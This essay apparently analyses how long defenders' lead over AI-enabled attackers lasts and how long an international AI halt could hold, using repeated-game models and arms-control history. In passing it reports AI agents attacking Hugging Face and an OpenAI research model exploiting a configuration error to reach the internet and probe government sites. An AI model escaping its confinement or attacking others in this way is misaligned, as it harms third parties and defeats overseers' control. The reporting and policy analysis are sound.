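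AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so they are not evidence of a similar lead in biology. The results also don't show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 has since come within two points of GPT-5.5 on Epoch's cyber index and within five of Mythos Preview. If the lag stays between four and seven months, then between January and April 2027 an open model could match GPT-6 Astra's success against the hardened network.

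An average lag can also hide large differences between models. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put one open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier and another, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a British and American study of hacking ability in which an earlier Kimi model scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Three weeks later, GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading US models on a test of finding known flaws. Attackers need only the best open model for their purpose, so the smallest lag matters more to defenders than the average.

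Some attackers are further behind than these figures suggest. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* presents evidence that open models are almost twice as far behind as public tests suggest. The largest open models also need expensive hardware. Mozilla's configuration for running Kimi K3 lists at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Models that fit on a home computer's graphics card take up to a year to match frontier models, according to an August 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An attacker working alone could avoid that delay by renting a larger model, but the company that rents it out might notice the attack.

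Other attackers may not lag behind defenders. Spies could steal a closed model, or a government could train its own. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may also overlook a dangerous capability until the model is in wide use, so that defenders and attackers learn of it at the same time. If the attacker is a misaligned frontier model, defenders may have nothing stronger to use against it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the frontier.

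### How long defences take

Programmers can often fix a flaw in days, but getting the fix onto users' computers takes much longer. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix, including some in British hospitals. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla explains that it ordinarily keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

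If half of the users who still lack a fix install it each month, about 6% are still exposed after four months and less than 1% after seven. For a program with 500 million users, that is about 31 million people after four months and 4 million after seven. A lead of four to seven months may be enough to protect most users of a browser that updates itself. It would protect far fewer factory machines and medical devices, which can run for years without updates.

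A fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows them where the flaw was. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, and the model turned eight of them into working attacks without human help. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, produced working attacks for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. Defenders who find a flaw months before anyone else may therefore have only days to protect people once they publish the fix.

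Vaccines take longer to make and much longer to distribute. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine eleven months later. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. By the end of 2021, about half of the world's population had received a full initial course, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose. Vaccinating half the world took almost two years, several times longer than the measured lags in AI.

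Several governments have since backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If they met it but distribution took another year, protecting half the world would take about fifteen months. An attacker might spend part of that time preparing, but defenders can't start on a specific vaccine until they know which pathogen to expect. Even with early access to an AI model that can design viruses, they wouldn't know which one an attacker will choose.

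### Giving defenders first access

In 2026 AI companies tried to lengthen the lead by letting defenders use strong cyber models first. Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Z.ai instead gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is about 7% of a lag of six to seven months.

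The best evidence that early access helps comes from Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous fourteen months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about fourteen times the earlier monthly rate. Early access may not explain all of the increase, because Mozilla also attributes it to better techniques for directing the models. In February an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 Firefox flaws, more than people had reported from all sources in any month of 2025, according to Anthropic.

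These figures count repairs, so they do not show how many attacks the repairs prevented. Mozilla also has expert staff and a browser that can update itself, which many other software makers and users lack. The blogger at jyn.dev argues in *a year to fix security* that the main difficulty now is deploying fixes, and that Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for defenders are running out of time because anyone can use a cheap version of GLM-5.3. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

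Restrictions on a closed model keep attackers away from frontier capabilities only until someone publishes an equally good open model, and they do not slow open developers. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly did not cover open models. Unless open developers accept longer delays, defenders' lead will depend mostly on how far open models are behind closed ones.

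### When both sides invest more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. In the search for software flaws, for example, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When neither side searches much, the attacker probably finds nothing. When both search a moderate amount, the attacker is likely to find something that the defender overlooked. When both search almost everywhere, the defender has repaired nearly everything the attacker finds.

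The table works through an invented program with 20 flaws. Each side finds each flaw with the same probability, q, and the two searches are independent. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender misses is

1 − (1 − q(1 − q))²⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can break in |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
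| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

If AI raised both sides from 1% to 50%, the program would become far less safe, but a further rise to 99.9% would make it safer than before AI arrived. Defenders need a lead most while both sides are in the middle of the table.

The example understates how well defenders would do if they got the same AI model earlier than attackers, because they would probably find many of the same flaws first. It also overstates their success by assuming that every user installs each repair immediately. Mozilla's 423 repairs in one month show that many flaws had remained in a carefully maintained program. If a series of stronger models each found fewer flaws in the same code, that would be better evidence that defenders were gaining.

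Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern does not guarantee that defenders can win at a realistic level of spending. Pilz and colleagues note that their review of military cases found wide variation, and that some weapons, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. Biotechnology may also favour the attacker.

### Defences that accumulate

Software defence is largely cumulative, because a flaw stays repaired once everyone has installed the fix. Mozilla is optimistic in *The zero-days are numbered*, writing that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Zero-days are flaws that attackers can use before anyone has a fix. For years, the industry thought it unrealistic to eliminate attacks that use them, and tried instead to make those attacks extremely expensive.

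That hope depends on new code as well as old. If programmers add ten flaws a month and defenders repair half of all existing flaws each month, about ten will remain after each round of repairs. To remove almost all of them, developers would have to use AI to check new code before releasing it, or write programs they can mathematically prove are safe. They would also have to replace old devices that nobody can update. Even perfect code would not stop an attacker from tricking an employee into handing over a password.

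Defences against engineered pathogens are harder to accumulate than defences for software, because nobody can rewrite the human body the way programmers rewrite a browser. A vaccine against one virus may not work against an altered version, immunity can fade, and every newborn starts without it. Sometimes there may be no good defence, however long the lead. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

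Some biological defences accumulate because they work against many pathogens. Filters that clean the air in buildings do not need a new design for each virus, and companies that sell DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. But this protection is slow to build. If owners fitted filters in 3% of the remaining unprotected buildings each year, it would take 23 years to halve the number of unprotected buildings. Defenders would have to start decades before the danger arrived, and a warning of a few months would help them little.

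A temporary lead could help make a field secure if defences accumulate there and attackers eventually run out of new methods. Defenders could then stay protected after losing the lead, though they would still have to maintain their defences. Pilz and colleagues add that when AI reaches its limit in a field, defenders with more chips can still run more copies of their models than most attackers can. Whether that would be enough depends on how strongly the field favours attack.

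If every new weapon needs its own defence, defenders have to keep their lead for as long as new weapons appear. With a constant 2% chance of failure for each new capability, they have a 36% chance of getting through fifty capabilities and a 13% chance of getting through a hundred. The chance of keeping a lead over misaligned AI also falls over time if developers keep building more capable systems. Software might become secure while these other races continue, but that would block only one kind of attack.

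## Why the reward for breaking an agreement grows

A worldwide agreement not to build more capable AI systems would spare defenders those races. Game theorists use repeated games to work out when the parties would keep such an agreement. In these games, the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to each other's earlier choices.

### The condition for restraint

Suppose two countries choose each year whether to hold back on AI or race. Each gets R for the year if both hold back and P if both race. A country that races while the other holds back gets T, but the other finds out by the end of the year, and both race from then on. Each country values a benefit next year at a fraction δ, such as 0.9, of the same benefit now.

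Keeping the agreement brings R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings T once and P every year after that, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose a country's yearly payoff is 3 if both sides keep the agreement (R) and 1 if both break it (P). If breaking it while the other side complies yields 5 (T), the country must give next year at least 0.5 times the weight it gives this year for keeping the agreement to be worthwhile. The required weight rises to 0.8 if T is 11 and to 0.95 if T is 41. The units are arbitrary, but in general, the larger the gain from breaking the agreement, the more each party has to care about the future.

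Politics can make the weight quite low. If a leader cares only about results while in office and has a 20% chance of losing office each year, they give next year a weight of 0.8 at most. Distrust lowers the weight too. If a country gives next year a weight of 0.95 but expects a 5% chance that the agreement will collapse for some other reason, its effective weight is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. That is enough to sustain the agreement when T is 11 but not when T is 41, so doubts about whether an agreement will last can help to end it.

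The condition also assumes that both countries prefer joint restraint to a race. A government that expects to win the race may value P more than R, and then it will not hold back, however patient it is.

### Why the gain rises during a halt

Overhang makes T larger as a halt goes on, because any country that breaks the agreement can use the cheaper chips and untried ideas. If T starts at 5 and grows by 20% a year, it reaches 11 after a little over four years and 41 after less than twelve. The required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.95 over the full period. An agreement could therefore fail even if the parties remained as patient and trusting as when they signed it.

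Economic growth adds to the temptation to break an agreement. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues expect countries without a ban to grow faster, which gives the others "a powerful incentive to defect". If AI raised one country's growth from 3% to 6% a year while the others stayed at 3%, its economy would grow by a third relative to theirs in ten years and double relative to theirs in 24.

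The hope of medical advances also makes T large. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year halt, and a government might believe that superintelligence could save many of them. As chips and algorithms improve, anyone willing to break the agreement could develop cures more easily, so T would rise from year to year even though the daily number of deaths changes slowly.

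Restraint by the leaders can also reduce what others gain by racing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This effect is strongest for followers and does little to reduce the gain for a country with its own leading researchers and many chips.

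### Breakout time

The repeated game assumes that a country that cheats keeps its advantage for only a year. Superintelligence might make the advantage permanent. A country that could keep T forever would gain by breaking the agreement whenever T was larger than R, however much it valued the future. The other parties would then have to stop it before it gained the advantage, because they could not punish it afterwards.

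Whether they can stop it depends on the breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for how long a party that leaves an agreement needs to build what the agreement forbids. The others have enough time if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose a country expels the inspectors from a monitored facility with 100,000 H100 chips. It needs four months to gather staff and prepare, and then about seven and a half months for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, so its breakout time is 11.5 months. If the other parties need one month to be sure what is happening and five to respond, they can act in time. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same breakout takes 6.5 months if it starts one year into the halt, and less than five if it starts after two. In the second case the other parties would respond too late, even if no chips had been hidden.

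### Fear of a shared catastrophe

The main reply to this gloomy picture is that a country has little to gain from building something that might kill its own people. In the earlier example with T at 11, suppose that breaking the agreement has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −50 to the country that does it. The expected gain from breaking it falls to

0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.9

If P is unchanged, the required weight drops from 0.8 to about 0.49. If the race that follows is also dangerous, P is lower and the required weight falls further.

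This protection depends on what the parties believe. The table gives the weight each would need for different beliefs about the chance of catastrophe.

| Believed chance of catastrophe | Weight needed if T is 11 | Weight needed if T is 41 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 20% | none | 0.91 |
| 40% | none | 0.44 |

When T is 11, a government that puts the risk above about 13% has no reason to break the agreement, however impatient it is. When T is 41, it would have to put the risk above about 42%. An estimate high enough to keep a government in the agreement in its early years might therefore be too low later, even if the government hasn't changed its mind.

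Some people already race despite believing the risk is substantial. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and a suggestion from Elon Musk that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. If rivals are racing anyway, a company that stops gives up its own gains and removes only its own share of the danger, so neither man is choosing between T and R. Cappelen and colleagues add that each party stands to keep most of the rewards of success, while everyone shares the risk. Fear may not be enough to start an agreement, though it can sustain an existing one.

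Beliefs can change quickly. In an April 2024 interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, Amodei said that governments can force industries to do what they want in an emergency such as a world war, but that AI was not yet such an emergency. By September 2026, he was convinced that companies must slow down. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could persuade governments in the same way if AI clearly caused them and developers could not easily have prevented them by adjusting the system. They expect people to blame accidents on human error or on some feature that engineers can remove.

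A halt depends on leaders believing that stronger AI is dangerous, and a successful halt could weaken that belief. Nobody would build stronger systems, so no new accidents with them would alarm the next generation of leaders. Safety research would also make cheating look less dangerous. If it cut the believed risk from 10% to 5% while T stayed at 11, the required weight would rise from 0.49 to 0.71. Governments might then be most tempted to break the agreement when safety research was going well but still unfinished.

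Fear of AI catastrophe also makes a country's threat to resume racing if another cheats less credible. Resuming the race would endanger the country making the threat, so the more it believes in the danger, the more reason a cheater has to doubt that it would follow through.

### The race after a collapse

The danger of the renewed race depends partly on how close the competitors are. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the chance that its AI is safe. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

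Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care s, the follower can overtake it only by taking less care than s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays behind if es is no larger than Δ, which lets the leader take care up to Δ/e. The chance of disaster is

1 − Δ/e

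or zero if the lead is larger than the enmity. With complete enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives 90%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the larger lead removes the danger completely, but the smaller one still leaves it at 80%.

A long halt could shrink leads, because followers would have years to learn methods the leaders already knew. The race after a collapse might then be more dangerous than the one the agreement interrupted. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy before any agreement, arguing that the company also draws others into the race by competing at the frontier to set an example on safety.

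Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams, more enmity between them and more information about their abilities can all raise the danger. Information can do so because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a reason to skimp on safety. OpenAI's decision to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, may have this drawback. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model describes a single race in which the teams cannot make an agreement. In a repeated game, parties need some information about each other to know whether the others are keeping their word.

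### Points of no return

Economic dependence on AI can make restraint less attractive even if T, the payoff from breaking the agreement, stays the same. Cappelen and colleagues warn of "points of no return" as people build AI into their private lives, culture and businesses and find it harder to resist further development. In the repeated game, this dependence lowers R, the payoff from mutual restraint. If T is 11 and R falls from 3 to 2, the weight each side must give to future payoffs for the agreement to hold rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

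The MIRI draft would reduce this problem by letting people keep using existing AI. Businesses and investors would still lose the improvements they had planned for. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Every such investment adds to the number of people who would lose money in a long halt.

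Dependence can work for or against an agreement. The Chinese edition of UA.News' article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports the journalist Reed Albergotti's argument that a slowdown could benefit AI companies, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

Rapid automation might also create public support for a ban by putting people out of work. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure whether this would outweigh the greater difficulty of removing AI from an economy that had come to rely on it. They also note that unrest is national, so angry workers in the United States would do little to change policy in China.

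### The record of restraint in 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version in force from 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Several short pauses followed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

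On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had recently signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination on the speed of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were good first steps but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

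OpenAI paused training again that month after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it blocked internet access, had AI agents search for ways out of its research systems, and repaired the flaws they found. Cappelen and colleagues predict a similar reaction, in which people treat an accident as a fault to correct and then carry on. OpenAI released a stronger model less than seven weeks later.

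The American government has encouraged safety measures but not a halt. In late September President Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping, China's leader, to share information about AI dangers. Condon reports that Trump then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot". In the repeated game, this is the position of a government that expects to do well in a race. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

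In the latest step, on 30 November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the delay. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continue and that Amodei has said he will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January. According to Diario TI, he describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

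On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). UA.News reports that OpenAI has also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competition law might treat one as collusion.

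These pauses are evidence that leading companies will make some sacrifice for safety, at least after a frightening incident. Investors did not obviously punish them. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, although that same day a broker recommended the shares and a major share index added the company.

These pauses are very weak evidence about an agreement meant to last decades. Even if Anthropic's current delay runs its full six weeks and "several weeks" means three, they add up to only about three months. An agreement that collapsed once a month on average would have a 5% chance of surviving that long, so the pauses barely rule out an average life of one month. Each company also acted alone and could resume whenever it chose. No company had to keep its word after finding that a rival had cheated, and no pause lasted long enough for the gain from breaking it to rise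 much.

### Making an agreement easier to keep

Governments can lower the required weight by changing any part of the repeated game. The table shows one change at a time, starting from T = 11, R = 3 and P = 1, which require a weight of 0.8.

| Change | Weight needed |
|---|---:|
| Others discover cheating after six months instead of a year | 0.64 |
| Others discover cheating after one month | 0.07 |
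| Shared benefits raise R to 5 | 0.60 |
| A one-off penalty lowers T to 7 | 0.67 |
| Lasting sanctions lower P to −3 | 0.57 |

Faster discovery helps so much because the cheat has less time to enjoy its gain. If T is the gain for a full year and discovery takes k years, the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If discovery took three years, the required weight would be 0.93. These figures assume that the others can cancel the cheat's advantage once they discover the cheating, so fast detection is worth much less if they cannot respond before the breakout is complete.

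The pauses of 2026 would have been hard for rivals to check. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that had promised to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks too long. Independent evaluators inside each company could shorten that delay, and Anthropic has begun to let such evaluators in. For checks between countries, the MIRI draft would rely on national intelligence agencies as well as its inspections.

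A shared rule would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out a scheme in which, when one developer discovers a dangerous capability, other developers pause too, and they resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. An analysis from Fudan University describes a similar proposal for laboratories in several countries, explaining that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants legal requirements because a single company that ignored voluntary limits could endanger the public.

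Scher and colleagues propose that countries joining the MIRI agreement receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those benefits raise R, and they would be especially valuable if they included medical AI, because a country that already had the best available treatments would gain less by cheating to get better ones. Countries that refused to cooperate could face economic sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

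Such penalties would probably work better against small countries than against the coalition's two leaders, the United States and China. If either broke the agreement, other countries might be unwilling to damage their own economies by cutting off trade with it. Deterring either one would therefore depend mainly on the other's ability to detect a breakout and respond in time.

Longer breakout times help, and governments could lengthen them by keeping fewer chips, spreading them among facilities in different countries or dismantling the largest clusters. Some of these measures would also reduce the benefits of permitted AI, because the same chips can run a hospital's software and train a forbidden model. The tradeoff can still be worthwhile. If dismantling clusters lowered R from 3 to 2.5 but cut T from 11 to 6, the required weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.7.

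Enforcement strong enough at the start may be too weak later. If T rose from 11 to 41 during a long halt, the other parties would need to add a penalty of 30 to keep the required weight at 0.8. That is almost four times the 8 that a country could have gained by cheating at the start.

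## How long arms control treaties and technology bans have lasted

Only history can show how long governments keep agreements, because repeated games model just when they have reason to. Nobody has tried a worldwide halt on AI, so the nearest comparisons are arms control treaties, environmental agreements and pauses in scientific research. The table lists twelve well-known cases, with ages as of late 2026. Each treaty's age runs from the date it took legal effect, often a year or more after governments signed it.

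| Agreement | Dates | Age | How it ended, or its present state | Compliance |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | 13 years | Expired after Japan gave notice | Mostly kept, though some ships were overweight |
| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958–1961 | Under 3 years | Soviet Union resumed testing | Kept until then |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970– | 56 years | In force; North Korea left in 2003 | Iraq, Libya and North Korea ran secret programmes |
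| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 years | United States withdrew | Soviet Union built a forbidden radar |
| Moratorium on recombinant DNA | 1974–1975 | 7 months | Safety rules replaced it | No known breach |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975– | 51 years | In force | Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 years | United States withdrew | Both sides destroyed their missiles; Washington later accused Russia of building a new one |
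| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1989– | 37 years | In force | Very good, apart from illegal production in the 2010s |
| Restraint on human cloning | 1997– | 29 years | National bans and scientific norms | No confirmed birth |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997– | 29 years | In force | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Landmine ban | 1999– | 27 years | In force; five countries left in 2025–26 | Mostly kept, but Yemeni forces laid mines in 2011 |
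| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 years | Expired on 5 February 2026 | Limits largely kept, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |

A treaty's age is a poor guide to how well its members kept it. In eight of the nine treaties in the table, at least one member seriously broke the rules within thirty years. The exception, the Washington Naval Treaty, lasted only thirteen years. Some of these breaches did limited harm. For example, illegal CFC production probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. But a single breach of an AI agreement could cause a catastrophe if it produced superintelligence.

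Governments sometimes keep a broken agreement in force. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so goes on honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

North Korea used its years in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to prepare to leave it. It joined in 1985, announced in 1993 that it would withdraw, and suspended that decision a day before it took effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that it owed only one more day's notice instead of the usual three months. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. To prevent this, the MIRI draft would require a country that withdraws to give up its large chip clusters, but someone would have to enforce that rule against a country that had just left.

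### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were the main sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or storing biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet government signed the treaty in 1972 and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its work included anthrax, plague and smallpox.

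The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspectors. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, 17 years after it took effect.

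This case is discouraging for plans that depend on whistleblowers. If 30,000 people worked in the programme throughout the 14 years before Pasechnik defected, they did 420,000 person-years of work before anyone revealed its scale. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would last 840 years on average before one exposed it. The real figure would probably be much lower, since most Soviet staff knew only a small part of the programme and few could leave the country. AI inspectors could also look for chips and power stations, whereas a factory for biological weapons can closely resemble one for vaccines.

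The convention is still in force. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for it, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The ABM Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to overwhelm the defences. The United States already had about 26,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union had nearly 12,000 (Budlong, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, 2021). *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that Nixon's government wanted to reduce weapons, make war less likely and gain an advantage over the Soviet Union.

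A 1974 amendment to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union one defensive site each, with up to 100 interceptors. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Each side checked the other's compliance mostly by satellite. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

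The treaty survived that dispute and lasted more than ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed. But by 2001, the American government was more worried about a few missiles from a country such as North Korea than about a massive Russian attack. It also had better interceptors to test, and Russia was too weak to start a new arms race. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. A day later, Russia abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

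An AI agreement could end the same way, without any cheating, if one government came to believe that it could control superintelligence or that its rival had fallen too far behind to respond.

Rivalry with a country outside an agreement can also weaken it. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. By then China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in that range, so the treaty restricted the United States in Asia but not its main rival there.

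### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee was most concerned about experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, enable them to make toxins, or insert genes from animal viruses into them. Such bacteria might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

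The letter included a plan for ending the pause. It called for an international meeting and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States. About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level to precautions, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. Other work could resume under these precautions, seven months after the pause began. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them a few years later, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

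Several conditions made this success easier. Few laboratories could do the experiments, a short delay did them little harm, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules. The scientists could also finish their task in months. They could test weakened bacteria without risking a disaster, whereas alignment researchers may have no safe way to test their methods on superintelligence.

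The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union secretly prepared a large series of tests and began it on 1 September 1961. Two months later it set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed testing within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, but it was much less prepared. Designs that had accumulated during the pause were ready for testing when it ended, which is a small example of overhang.

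After the collapse, the three governments reached a better agreement. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hardest to check. That treaty is still in force after 63 years.

### Studies of how long agreements last

Governments often choose an end date when they make an agreement. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, more than half of which had a limited term. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, which describes the same sample, more than 80% of economic agreements had a limited term, compared with just over half of environmental agreements. Most agreements (70%) also had a withdrawal clause, which lets members leave early, and 19% had an escape clause, which lets members temporarily suspend some of their duties.

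Koremenos argues that an agreement which expires on schedule has not necessarily failed, just as medical treatment has not failed when a broken leg heals and the hospital visits stop. A fixed term can make cooperation last longer. When governments negotiated coffee export quotas in 1962, established producers such as Brazil wanted to keep their large shares, while African countries expected their own production to grow. A permanent division would have been very hard to agree on, so the governments accepted a temporary one and renegotiated it several times over the next two decades. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that period.

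Koremenos argued in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that states choose fixed terms more often when they are uncertain about the future. Few subjects are more uncertain than AI, so her findings favour a series of renewable agreements over one permanent treaty. The danger is that somebody might use a gap between agreements to build superintelligence. When a coffee agreement lapses, by comparison, prices may swing for a year or two before governments sign another.

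New START is a recent example of such a gap. It capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that the Biden administration extended it for the full five years without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons the treaty did not cover. The extension took effect on 3 February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, two days before the treaty would have expired. The two countries had no successor ready when the extension ended.

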